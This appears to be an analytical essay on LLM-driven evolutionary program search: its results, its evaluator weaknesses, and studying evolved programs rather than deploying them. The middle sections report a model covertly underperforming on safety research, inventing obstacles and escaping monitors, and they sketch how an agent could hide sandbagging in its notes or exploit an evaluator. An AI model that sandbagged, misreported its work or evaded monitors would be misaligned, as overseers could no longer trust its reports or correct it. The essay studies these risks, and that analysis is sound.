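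The largest single improvement also shows how hard the results can be to review. An earlier version of the kernel checked whether a correction was needed and skipped it if not. The agent removed the check, so the kernel always calculates the correction and multiplies by 1 where nothing needs correcting. Because every thread now follows the same path, the agent could replace a memory barrier, which keeps operations in the right order, with a weaker, faster one. This made one type of attention 8.1% faster. The change is small, but a reviewer has to know the chip well to confirm that the weaker barrier is safe.

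Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, go further and remove the controller. Their system, ReASearch, gives an agent tools for scoring a program, requesting an edit, running its own Python code and writing lessons to a file. The agent decides when to use each tool, return to an earlier version or stop. Li and colleagues compared ReASearch with AdaEvolve, a loop with an outer controller, using the same language models and the same limit on evaluator calls. Higher is better in every row of the table.

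| Task | AdaEvolve, GPT-5 | ReASearch, GPT-5 | AdaEvolve, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ReASearch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | 2.610 | 2.623 | 2.630 | 2.636 |
| Packing 32 circles | 2.707 | 2.938 | 2.810 | 2.940 |
| Spreading out 12 points | 0.0310 | 0.0314 | 0.0255 | 0.0326 |
| Transaction scheduling | 3,636 | 4,237 | 4,292 | 4,032 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles), test accuracy | 5.0% | 11.7% | 12.5% | 50.0% |

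The third task is to place 12 points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The agent noticed that its best arrangement was highly symmetric. It used the symmetry to reduce the 24 coordinates to two unknowns, then solved the remaining equation to 50 digits. A generator without memory would be less likely to do this.

The comparison isn't quite equal, because the limit covers only calls to the official evaluator. More than 70% of the agent's tool calls in the prompt and program tasks ran its own Python code, which didn't count toward the limit. A script can check a circle packing about as well as the evaluator can, so ReASearch may have tested many more ideas than the number of evaluator calls it was allowed.

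When ReASearch evolves prompts, the agent also chooses the final one after reviewing the whole run. It may pick a prompt that didn't have the best score, or write a new one that the search never tested. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the chosen prompts led to 53.3% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for GEPA's. Li and colleagues reasonably defend this design by pointing out that scores from a few tasks are noisy. But it lets the model's judgment overrule the score, which decides the winning program even in independent sampling.

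In the Station environment, several agents choose their own research directions and share their findings, also without a central controller. Its first version gave them a score to maximize. According to *The Station* (2025), the agents packed 32 circles with radii summing to 2.93957, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. Du and Chung (2026) then removed the score in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*

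Six agents, built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, worked on a research question from a published paper, such as whether a network trained to solve a box-pushing game forms internal plans. The agents ran experiments and wrote papers for each other. A supervising agent held them to their research proposals, and every 50 rounds they had to consider whether human researchers would find their work important. Another agent then combined the findings into a report of about 8,000 words.

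With no internet access, the agents recovered 62.7% of the findings in three such papers. OpenAI's Codex, working as a team of agents under a central agent, recovered 15.4%, and AI Scientist-v2 recovered 14.4% to 20.6%, depending on its model. The oldest of the three papers, from 2025, could have been in the models' training data. That can't explain the whole difference, though, because the other systems used some of the same models and recovered only 6% to 19% of that paper's findings.

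Du and Chung also found that the agents put considerable effort into directions that human researchers consider uninteresting or unpromising. In circle packing, such poor judgment wastes time but can't raise a bad packing's score. The later version of Station replaces the score with the agents' judgment, so a person has to read the report to find out whether the work is good. Because this version has no evaluator, it is no longer an evolutionary coding loop.

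### Searches that train the model

In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) consider AlphaEvolve's frozen weights a limitation because its models can't internalize the strategies that emerge during the search. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes two systems, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, that update the model by reinforcement learning while they search.

TTT-Discover keeps a fixed controller, as Chen and colleagues point out. One round works roughly like this:

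1. A fixed rule, borrowed from programs that play Go, chooses an earlier solution to build on. It balances promising solutions against ones that the search has explored less.
2. The language model writes new candidates based on that solution.
3. The evaluator scores them.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring candidates become more likely.
5. The controller stores solutions for later rounds, again by fixed rules.

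Only the fourth step is missing from a standard loop. In its simplest form, such an update is

θ ← θ + η · (1/N) · Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ ln q(yᵢ).

Here θ stands for the weights, N for the number of candidates, rᵢ for the score of candidate yᵢ, r̄ for the average score, and q(yᵢ) for the probability that the model writes yᵢ. ∇ gives the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The update makes candidates with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. Practical systems use more elaborate versions of this rule.

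Training the model during the search makes an exploit harder to remove. Suppose 1% of the model's programs exploit a flaw in the evaluator, and each round of training triples the odds that a new program does. The odds start at 1 to 99. After five rounds they are 243 to 99, so about 71% of new programs contain the exploit. If the weights were frozen, deleting the affected programs from the archive would bring the share back to 1%. Because training has changed the weights, the user also has to discard the trained weights.

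Evidence from reinforcement learning therefore applies much more directly to these systems than to AlphaEvolve. They could have the side effects that Hoy and colleagues measured, or the broader misalignment that can follow when a model learns to hack. It is unclear whether training on a single mathematical problem would be enough to cause this, since it covers a much narrower range of situations than those experiments did. A user can also limit the damage by using the trained copy for one problem and then deleting it.

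*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenEvolve with frozen models, and its "reward" is just the evaluator's score. The word "reinforced" therefore doesn't always mean that a system trains its model.

Models can also learn from the search more slowly if developers train later models on the loop's results, as Novikov and colleagues suggest. This is easier to control in one respect, because developers have time to check the winning programs before they train on them. But unlike a temporary copy made for one problem, the resulting model might serve many people in unrelated work, and it could also become the generator in the next loop. Each run would still have frozen weights, so someone who inspected a single run would miss the training between runs.

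### Systems that help write their own evaluator

Some evaluators are too slow or expensive to run on thousands of candidates, for instance when each test needs a laboratory experiment or a full training run. Developers then often use a proxy, such as a model that predicts the result. *Janus* (2026) shows how this can fail in protein engineering. A proxy learned to predict the brightness of a fluorescent protein from variants close to the natural one. As the search moved away from those variants, the predicted score of the selected proteins rose to about 5.6, while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

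Janus therefore evolves the evaluator along with the algorithms. This can correct the proxy's mistakes, but it also means a person no longer writes the whole objective.

How much control the person loses depends on what the proxy decides. If it only picks which 10 of 1,000 candidates go on to the full test, a candidate that exploits the proxy wastes one test and fails, and the person's own evaluator still chooses the winner. But a good candidate that the proxy underrates is discarded without anyone noticing. If the proxy also chooses the winner, its errors directly affect the final program.

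When agents design their own tests, so that each candidate defines its own evaluation, the candidates' scores can't be reliably compared. *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, by Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues, considers this problem for agents that improve machine-learning models and use shorter training runs or less data as proxies. It proposes a proxy that adapts during the search but stays outside the candidates.

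Keeping the program and its evaluator separate doesn't help if the same language model writes both and makes the same mistake in each. A model that fails to account for very long jobs when it writes a scheduler may also omit them from the simulator that tests the scheduler. The scheduler would then get a high score without any attempt to cheat. Occasional tests with an evaluator that people wrote independently would catch this.

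### What the generator's own tendencies could do

The language model can also influence the search through tendencies from its earlier training. For example, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior.

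OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but didn't find the exact cause. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no drop.

The experiment gave a model similar tasks with different descriptions of their purpose, and at least one leading model does respond to such differences. A similar test would show whether a coding loop responds to effects its evaluator doesn't measure. People already use coding loops for safety research, as Google's researchers did when they evolved probes for Gemini.

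Selection would correct some underperformance. As a simplification, suppose that 16% of a model's programs solve a task under one description and 10% under the other. The chance that at least one of 20 programs solves it is 97% in the first case and 88% in the second. With 100 programs, success is nearly certain in both. But if the model avoids the best method in every program it writes, the evaluator can't select it. OpenAI's averages don't show which of these patterns is more common.

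The table shows how selection by score would treat different tendencies.

| Effect on the score | Example | What selection does |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it in some programs | Deliberately slow code | Removes most cases |
| Lowers it in every program | Never using the best method | Can't correct it |
| None | A security hole that the tests don't cover | Leaves it in the code |
| Raises it | An exploit of the evaluator | Spreads it |

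Changes that don't affect the score can build up along a lineage. If each edit has a 1% chance of adding a security hole, and later edits never remove one, the program has a 14% chance of containing at least one after 15 edits and a 33% chance after 40. The holes survive because they are in programs that also contain improvements. Scoring simplicity or running time would remove some of them, but a security hole may take no extra code or time.

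An agent that runs the search has more ways to underperform than a model in a standard loop, where the controller tests every program and records its score, so the model can't abandon a working solution after submitting it. AVO's agent decides which ideas to test and commit. ReASearch's agent also writes the lessons that guide its later decisions, and could record a promising approach as a dead end. The archive would then look normal, and people would have to read the agent's conversation to find the problem.

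Reading the agent's reasoning may not be enough either. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that when researchers instructed the model to evade monitors that read its reasoning, it could. This doesn't show that the model does so without being told to, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

Training the model during the search could reduce some of these tendencies. If the model holds back and its score drops, the update makes that behavior less likely. But the update does not systematically discourage security holes that no test covers. Reinforcement learning also does not reliably make a model try harder on every kind of task, since OpenAI found that Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning.

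### What a more restricted loop gives up

A user can avoid these newer designs and keep short model calls, a sealed test environment and an evaluator that the generator can't change. This lowers performance on some tasks, and a few experiments show roughly how much.

For mathematical constructions, using a fixed controller seems to sacrifice little performance. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* describes a loop with one model call per iteration, a single script and an independent verifier. The loop keeps only the best program so far, with no archive, and was enough to set the paper's ten records. AlphaEvolve's 2.93794 for 32 circles is also within 0.1% of ReASearch's result, so much of AdaEvolve's deficit on that problem probably comes from something other than its fixed controller.

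The Zarankiewicz problem is to find the largest number of ones that fit in a grid of zeros and ones if no three rows and three columns may have ones at all nine crossings. Bhan and colleagues ran a standard loop on 44 open cases, at about $15 to $30 each, and settled three. For instance, the maximum for an 11 by 21 grid is 116. Other researchers had already proved upper limits, so a grid that reaches the limit settles its case, and anyone can check the grid. Two of the seven best programs did little more than print a finished grid.

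Restricted loops fall further behind on difficult engineering tasks. On three kernel tasks, AVO beat the best of three more restricted loops by 22% to 39%. Every method had the same hardware and up to 11 hours per task, though equal time doesn't guarantee equal use of a language model. On ARC-AGI-2, AdaEvolve solved a quarter as many test puzzles as ReASearch with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results fit Branwen's prediction that systems with more control over their own search will win. But ShinkaEvolve, which has a fixed controller, scored 4,329 on transaction scheduling, more than ReASearch did with either model.

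In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues replace the fixed rules with autonomous agents because they think these rules limit what agents can do on open-ended problems. But agents benefit from some outside control. Without the mechanism that detects when AVO's agent is stuck, a 24-hour search produced a kernel that took 34.6 microseconds instead of 18.4. The agent kept switching between fast programs that gave wrong results and correct ones that were slow, among other unproductive habits.

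A loop may be able to get much of the benefit of an agent without giving up its controller. ReASearch's agent controls the search, but it also has a memory and can run its own code. When Li and colleagues removed memory and code execution separately, code execution mattered most on ARC-AGI-2 and memory mattered most on long prompt tasks. A loop could offer both in a sealed environment while a fixed controller still chose the parents and recorded every score.

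*AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a partly agentic design that keeps the separate populations of an evolutionary loop but has a persistent agent run each one and carry out its own experiments. Each agent submits candidates for formal evaluation through a separate tool. Comparing this design with a matched version without the experiments can measure how much they contribute, which most comparisons of complete systems can't do.

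Capable agents can work in isolation, as Station's results without internet access show, but the isolation has to rest on more than instructions. One agent in *EdgeKernelBench* (2026) is instructed to keep hidden test data and the scoring process separate from its work. An agent could ignore that instruction, so it matters more that a trusted evaluator produces the final score.

People can also still review the result. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) let an agent work unattended for 11 hours on one of Google's open-source projects. The project has nearly 17,000 automatic tests, but human reviewers decided what to release. They accepted two of the agent's optimizations and rejected four.

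## Can people learn from the evolved programs without deploying them?

A company that doesn't trust an evolved scheduler can still have its engineers read it, learn what they can and write their own scheduler. A hidden fault in the evolved code would then never reach the company's customers. The idea that an AI system could be useful purely as something to study is older than AlphaEvolve.

### Microscope AI

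Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes a version of this idea that Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI studying the inner workings of neural networks, called "microscope AI". People train a model to predict data, then use interpretability tools, which examine a network from the inside, to find out what it has learned. They act on that knowledge themselves instead of having the model act. Olah's example is Google Translate, where a microscope would give a linguist direct access to what the network has learned about languages, rather than just its translations.

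Olah thinks models trained only to predict can go wrong in fewer ways than agents trained by reinforcement learning. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Steven Byrnes wrote that the model is safe because it doesn't consider what its outputs will lead to.

The hard part is understanding the network. Olah hoped for tools that would translate a network into code that people can understand, even if the code were as long as the Linux kernel. In a later review in the same discussion, Daniel Filan used Go as a test. Players had learned a great deal from the moves and winning probabilities of superhuman Go programs, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge gained by looking inside them. Olah thought that microscopes would probably not be competitive with agents. He saw some hope if the leading group of developers had very good tools and were far ahead of everyone else.

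A coding loop avoids the translation problem because its output is already code. But to get that code, somebody has to run the search, which executes thousands of programs nobody has read. A study-only policy can therefore cover the final program but not the search. It would keep a scheduler that drops transactions from handling real payments, but it wouldn't stop a candidate program from attacking the test environment or protect a reader from comments that make a bad program look good.

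### Where the knowledge ends up

What a run has found is easy to study if it is in the program or in the object the program constructs, but not if it is still in the language model's weights.

AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which the white paper gives in full, puts the knowledge in the program. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that a job would take up, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine the score

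−( c + m + m/c + c/m )

and prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to the least when c and m are equal, so the rule favors machines that would run out of processors and memory at the same rate. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free scores −2.5. A machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.9, and the job would leave it with 56 gigabytes and only two processors to make use of them. An engineer can learn this principle in a few minutes. A reader can also see what the rule ignores, such as how long a job has been waiting.

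In search mode, the programs are hard to interpret, and most of the knowledge is in the object they produce. Georgiev and colleagues describe one case in which the constructions inspired a paper by their coauthor, the mathematician Terence Tao. But some objects teach very little. For example, a list of the centers and radii of 26 circles shows where the circles go but doesn't explain why they go there.

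Programs evolved in generalizer mode are better suited to study. Each program must solve the problem for every size of input, and the evaluator scores it on many sizes. A list of finished answers can't do this, so a successful program has to contain a general rule. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve generalized better when they showed it good solutions only for small sizes.

### Kakeya sets: a program, a proof and a check

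The most complete example of this kind of study concerns Kakeya sets. The setting is a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is prime. The coordinates wrap around, so a line that leaves the grid on one side comes back in on the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to find one with as few points as possible.

For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. When p is 5, the set has 53 of the 125 points in the grid. Most of the set comes from square numbers. Counting zero, (p + 1)/2 of the p possible values are squares, and for each value of the first coordinate the set has one point for every pair of squares. With p = 5 this gives 5 × 3² = 45 points, and two smaller pieces add the other 8.

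Georgiev and colleagues went from the program to a proof in four steps:

1. AlphaEvolve, in generalizer mode, produced a program that builds the set for any suitable prime.
2. Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, worked out a formula for the size of the set and a proof.
3. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. If they matched, the proof was probably right.
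4. In one case, another Google system, AlphaProof, rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The last step worked only because the proof was fairly elementary and Lean's library already contained every result the proof needed. Lean also confirms only the statement it is given, so a person still has to check that the statement describes the intended set.

In four dimensions, the last two steps failed. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves. The size of the set had no exact formula, only an approximation with an error of order p^1.5, so the researchers couldn't compare a formula with the sizes they had computed. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof. The researchers checked it by hand, and did the same in five dimensions.

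The new sets were only slightly smaller than known ones. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction matched a published one, up to trivial changes of variable, everywhere outside a three-dimensional part of the grid. The researchers hadn't given it that paper, so the language model may have learned the construction in training or rediscovered it. The evolved program doesn't show which happened, so some of the knowledge behind it may have come from the model's weights and be impossible to trace.

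### Nikodym sets: people improve on the program

With Nikodym sets, people contributed much more. The goal is to remove as many points as possible from a full grid while ensuring that every grid point, removed or not, still lies on a line whose other points all remain. *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (Tao, 2025) traces the result from AlphaEvolve's first suggestion to a theorem. The table gives the three-dimensional case for a large grid with q points along each side.

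| Construction | Points removed, roughly | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve: remove eight curved surfaces | 8q² | Suggested by numerical tests |
| Deep Think: let the number of surfaces grow with q | 2q² ln q | Heuristic argument |
| Remove random points | 2q² ln q | Proved |
| Remove random quadratic surfaces | 2.89q² ln q | Conjecture |
| Tao: remove quadratic surfaces, then repair the set | 2.44q² ln q | Proved |

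Deep Think's output included a caveat that its argument wasn't rigorous. The researchers examined the argument and noticed that a much simpler idea gives the same number. If each point is removed with probability c · ln q / q, the q − 1 other points on a line through a given point all survive with a probability of about q^(−c). Roughly q² lines pass through each point, so about q^(2−c) of them remain intact on average. This number grows with q as long as c is below 2, and for large q it is very likely that every point has at least one intact line. The number of removed points can therefore come as close as one likes to 2q² ln q.

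Studying the heuristics further suggested an improvement. Every surface removes about q² points, whatever its degree (the highest power in its equation), but the degree affects how many lines the surface misses. A typical line misses a quadratic surface with probability 1/2, a cubic one with probability 1/3, and one of high degree with probability 1/e, or about 0.37. Quadratic surfaces meet the fewest lines, so it should be possible to remove more of them. If each of k surfaces misses half of the lines, some of the q² lines through a point should miss all k surfaces as long as 2^k is less than q². This allows k to reach 2 ln q / ln 2, or about 2.89 ln q.

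Deep Think found a flaw in this plan. If a point lies on one of the removed quadratic surfaces, nearly every line through it meets that surface a second time and loses a point. According to Deep Think, the method could therefore handle only two surfaces. Tao got around the problem by putting some random points back and adding lines for the few points that still had none. These changes, which no AI tool suggested, led to a proof for 2.44q² ln q. The larger figure is still a conjecture.

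Tao calls the proof entirely human-generated but says the computer's partial results and heuristics were instrumental in finding it. This comes close to an ideal study-only strategy. Nobody deployed AlphaEvolve's program, and because the proof doesn't depend on the program, an error in the program couldn't affect the theorem.

Learning from the evolved programs also took a great deal of expertise. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem used it. Experts are also needed to recognize what is new. AlphaEvolve found a Nikodym set in two dimensions and Deep Think verified it, but the mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer then pointed out that the set was a special case of a known construction.

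### What users look at

Most users don't study evolved code this closely. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* follows 11 mathematicians from outside Google who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. A single experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. The mathematicians judged progress mainly from the chart of scores, the objects the programs constructed and pictures of those objects. They also had short summaries written by a language model, which were vague but helped them decide which programs to examine more closely.

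A mathematician who wants only a construction can reasonably discard the program that found it without reading it, as long as anyone can check the construction. But some users also wanted the idea behind a good program so that they could apply it to other problems, and a picture of the construction may not show that idea.

The mathematicians steered their experiments mostly by starting new runs. They began with short runs, looked for mistakes and changed the evaluator before starting a run of several days. One wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible, but the score counted only complete solutions. A member of Google's team suggested giving partial credit, with a high enough penalty for missed edges that complete solutions would still score highest. *EvoMaestro* (2026), which presents a more interactive loop, confirms that existing systems give experts little chance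 to intervene during a run.

An AI assistant wrote the first version of each evaluator from the user's description, and some users rarely write code. One learned only the day before the interview that users could edit the code by hand. Such users can notice a suspicious picture, but they would have trouble finding a flaw in the evaluator or a program. Google employees carried out the study, and it didn't test how accurate the summaries were or how well users understood the winning programs.

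### Evolving programs that people can read

In science, people often want to understand the program itself. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, used AlphaEvolve to find out how humans, monkeys, rats and fruit flies learn from rewards. In each experiment, a subject repeatedly chose between options whose payoffs it had to discover. An evolved program had to predict the subject's next choice from the subject's past choices and rewards.

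The researchers ran AlphaEvolve twice on each dataset. The first run selected programs only for accurate predictions. The best programs were more accurate than the models experts built by hand and about as accurate as neural networks. However, these programs were long, repetitive and hard to understand.

The second run rewarded simplicity and rejected any program whose accuracy fell below a fixed floor. The measure of simplicity was Halstead effort, an estimate of how hard a program is to understand. It multiplies a program's volume V by its difficulty D:

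V = (N₁ + N₂) · log₂(n₁ + n₂) and D = (n₁/2) · (N₂/n₂).

N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of operators (such as plus signs) and operands (such as variables), and n₁ and n₂ count only the distinct ones. The floors required a program to keep 50%, 75% or 90% of the gain in accuracy over the hand-built model.

| Required share of the gain | Effort compared with the most accurate program | Could the researchers understand it? |
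|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | Readily |
| 75% | 14% | Fully, with moderate effort |
| 90% | 30% | Often not fully |

Making the programs more readable thus makes their predictions moderately less accurate. The simplest programs took only about 59% as much effort to understand as the hand-built models, as measured by Halstead effort, and 54 of the 58 evolved programs predicted choices significantly better than those models. Halstead effort ignores comments and layout, so a language model then rewrote the simplified programs for clarity, and an automatic test on random inputs checked that they still behaved the same.

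Reading the programs led to new predictions. Psychologists usually assume that the more often people have made a choice, the more likely they are to return to it. In two of the programs for human subjects, this tendency vanished as soon as the person chose something else. The programs also implied that, beyond a certain point, a longer run of one choice makes people less likely to return to it. The researchers looked for this pattern in the data and found it. Most of the programs for monkeys kept an option's novelty separate from its expected reward, while earlier models had mostly combined the two.

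Kasenberg and colleagues warn that such a program is only a hypothesis, since a program can predict choices well without working the way a brain does. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to model how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors, and it includes the same caveat. In The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI*, neuroscientists describe using another evolutionary loop to find equations for how single neurons respond to images. Their prompts included plots showing where earlier programs had failed to match the recordings.

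A study-only strategy works best for experiments like these. The researchers wanted an explanation, so they lost nothing by not deploying the program, and they could test it on data the search hadn't used.

### Most evolved programs are for use

In engineering, a program saves money only if someone runs it. Novikov and colleagues report that the data center rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in the software that trains Gemini, which made the multiplication kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. For Google's AI chips, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and the new version had to pass tests confirming that it still calculated correctly.

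Novikov and colleagues report that by May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. One of its circuits was built into the silicon even though Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called it counterintuitive. AlphaEvolve also cut by 20% the extra writing that Google's Spanner database does for each request. In two days, it found better rules for what to keep in a cache, work that had taken people months.

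Customers of the cloud service use it in the same way. The delivery company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4% and saves over 15,000 kilometers of driving a year. Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. According to the Chinese technology site IT168, Google charges by the size of the task and the length of the search, so customers pay the same whether they install the result or only read it.

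People can learn from evolved programs without deploying them because the code is readable, but readable code is also easier to deploy, which makes people less inclined to stop at studying it. Engineers can review and test an evolved function like any other code, predict how it will treat an unusual job, and change one line if something goes wrong, whereas fixing a neural network usually means retraining it.

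With very short programs, there is almost no difference between studying and deploying. An engineer who has read the data center rule can retype it from memory, and the data center will then behave exactly as it would have with the original file. The review is still worthwhile, because a person now understands the rule and takes responsibility for it.

### Faster AI development

Some harm doesn't depend on whether the loop or the program is an agent. If a faster kernel brings dangerous AI systems closer, it does so whether a machine installs it or a person reads it and writes an equivalent. In Hubinger's account, Olah's work raises the same problem. Olah agreed that understanding neural networks better would probably speed up AI development, but was willing to bet that the safety benefits would be larger.

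Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He was discussing how companies could slow down together if they needed to. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

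However, the gains that Google has reported from AlphaEvolve are small by comparison. At a sixfold improvement per year, developers gain 1% about every two days. The Gemini kernel was therefore equivalent to about two days of ordinary progress, and the recovered data center capacity to less than that. The comparison is rough, because a faster kernel performs the same operations in less time, whereas Epoch AI's figure measures the reduction in operations needed. Amdahl's law also limits how much a single faster kernel can shorten training. If making the kernel 1.23 times as fast saved 1% of the training time, it had taken up only about 5% of that time.

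Even a large speedup of one kind of work has a limited effect on overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labor, and progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training. Kaplan also still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

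These figures weaken the argument that AlphaEvolve has already sped up AI development much, but they are weaker evidence about future speedups. Google's kernels and schedulers were already highly optimized, so there was little left to gain. A loop that found a better training method, instead of a faster way to run the existing one, could have a much larger effect. Savings from separate discoveries also multiply, and a search that takes two days instead of months allows many more discoveries.

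Outsiders will have trouble measuring this. When the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. If so, knowledge can speed up AI development without anyone handing over a program.

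Studying the programs without deploying them therefore does little to prevent this harm, unless the people who study them also refrain from using or sharing what they learn. Restricting which problems people give to a loop would be more effective. The same loop might find both a better attention kernel, which helps train language models, and a better packing of 26 circles, which doesn't.
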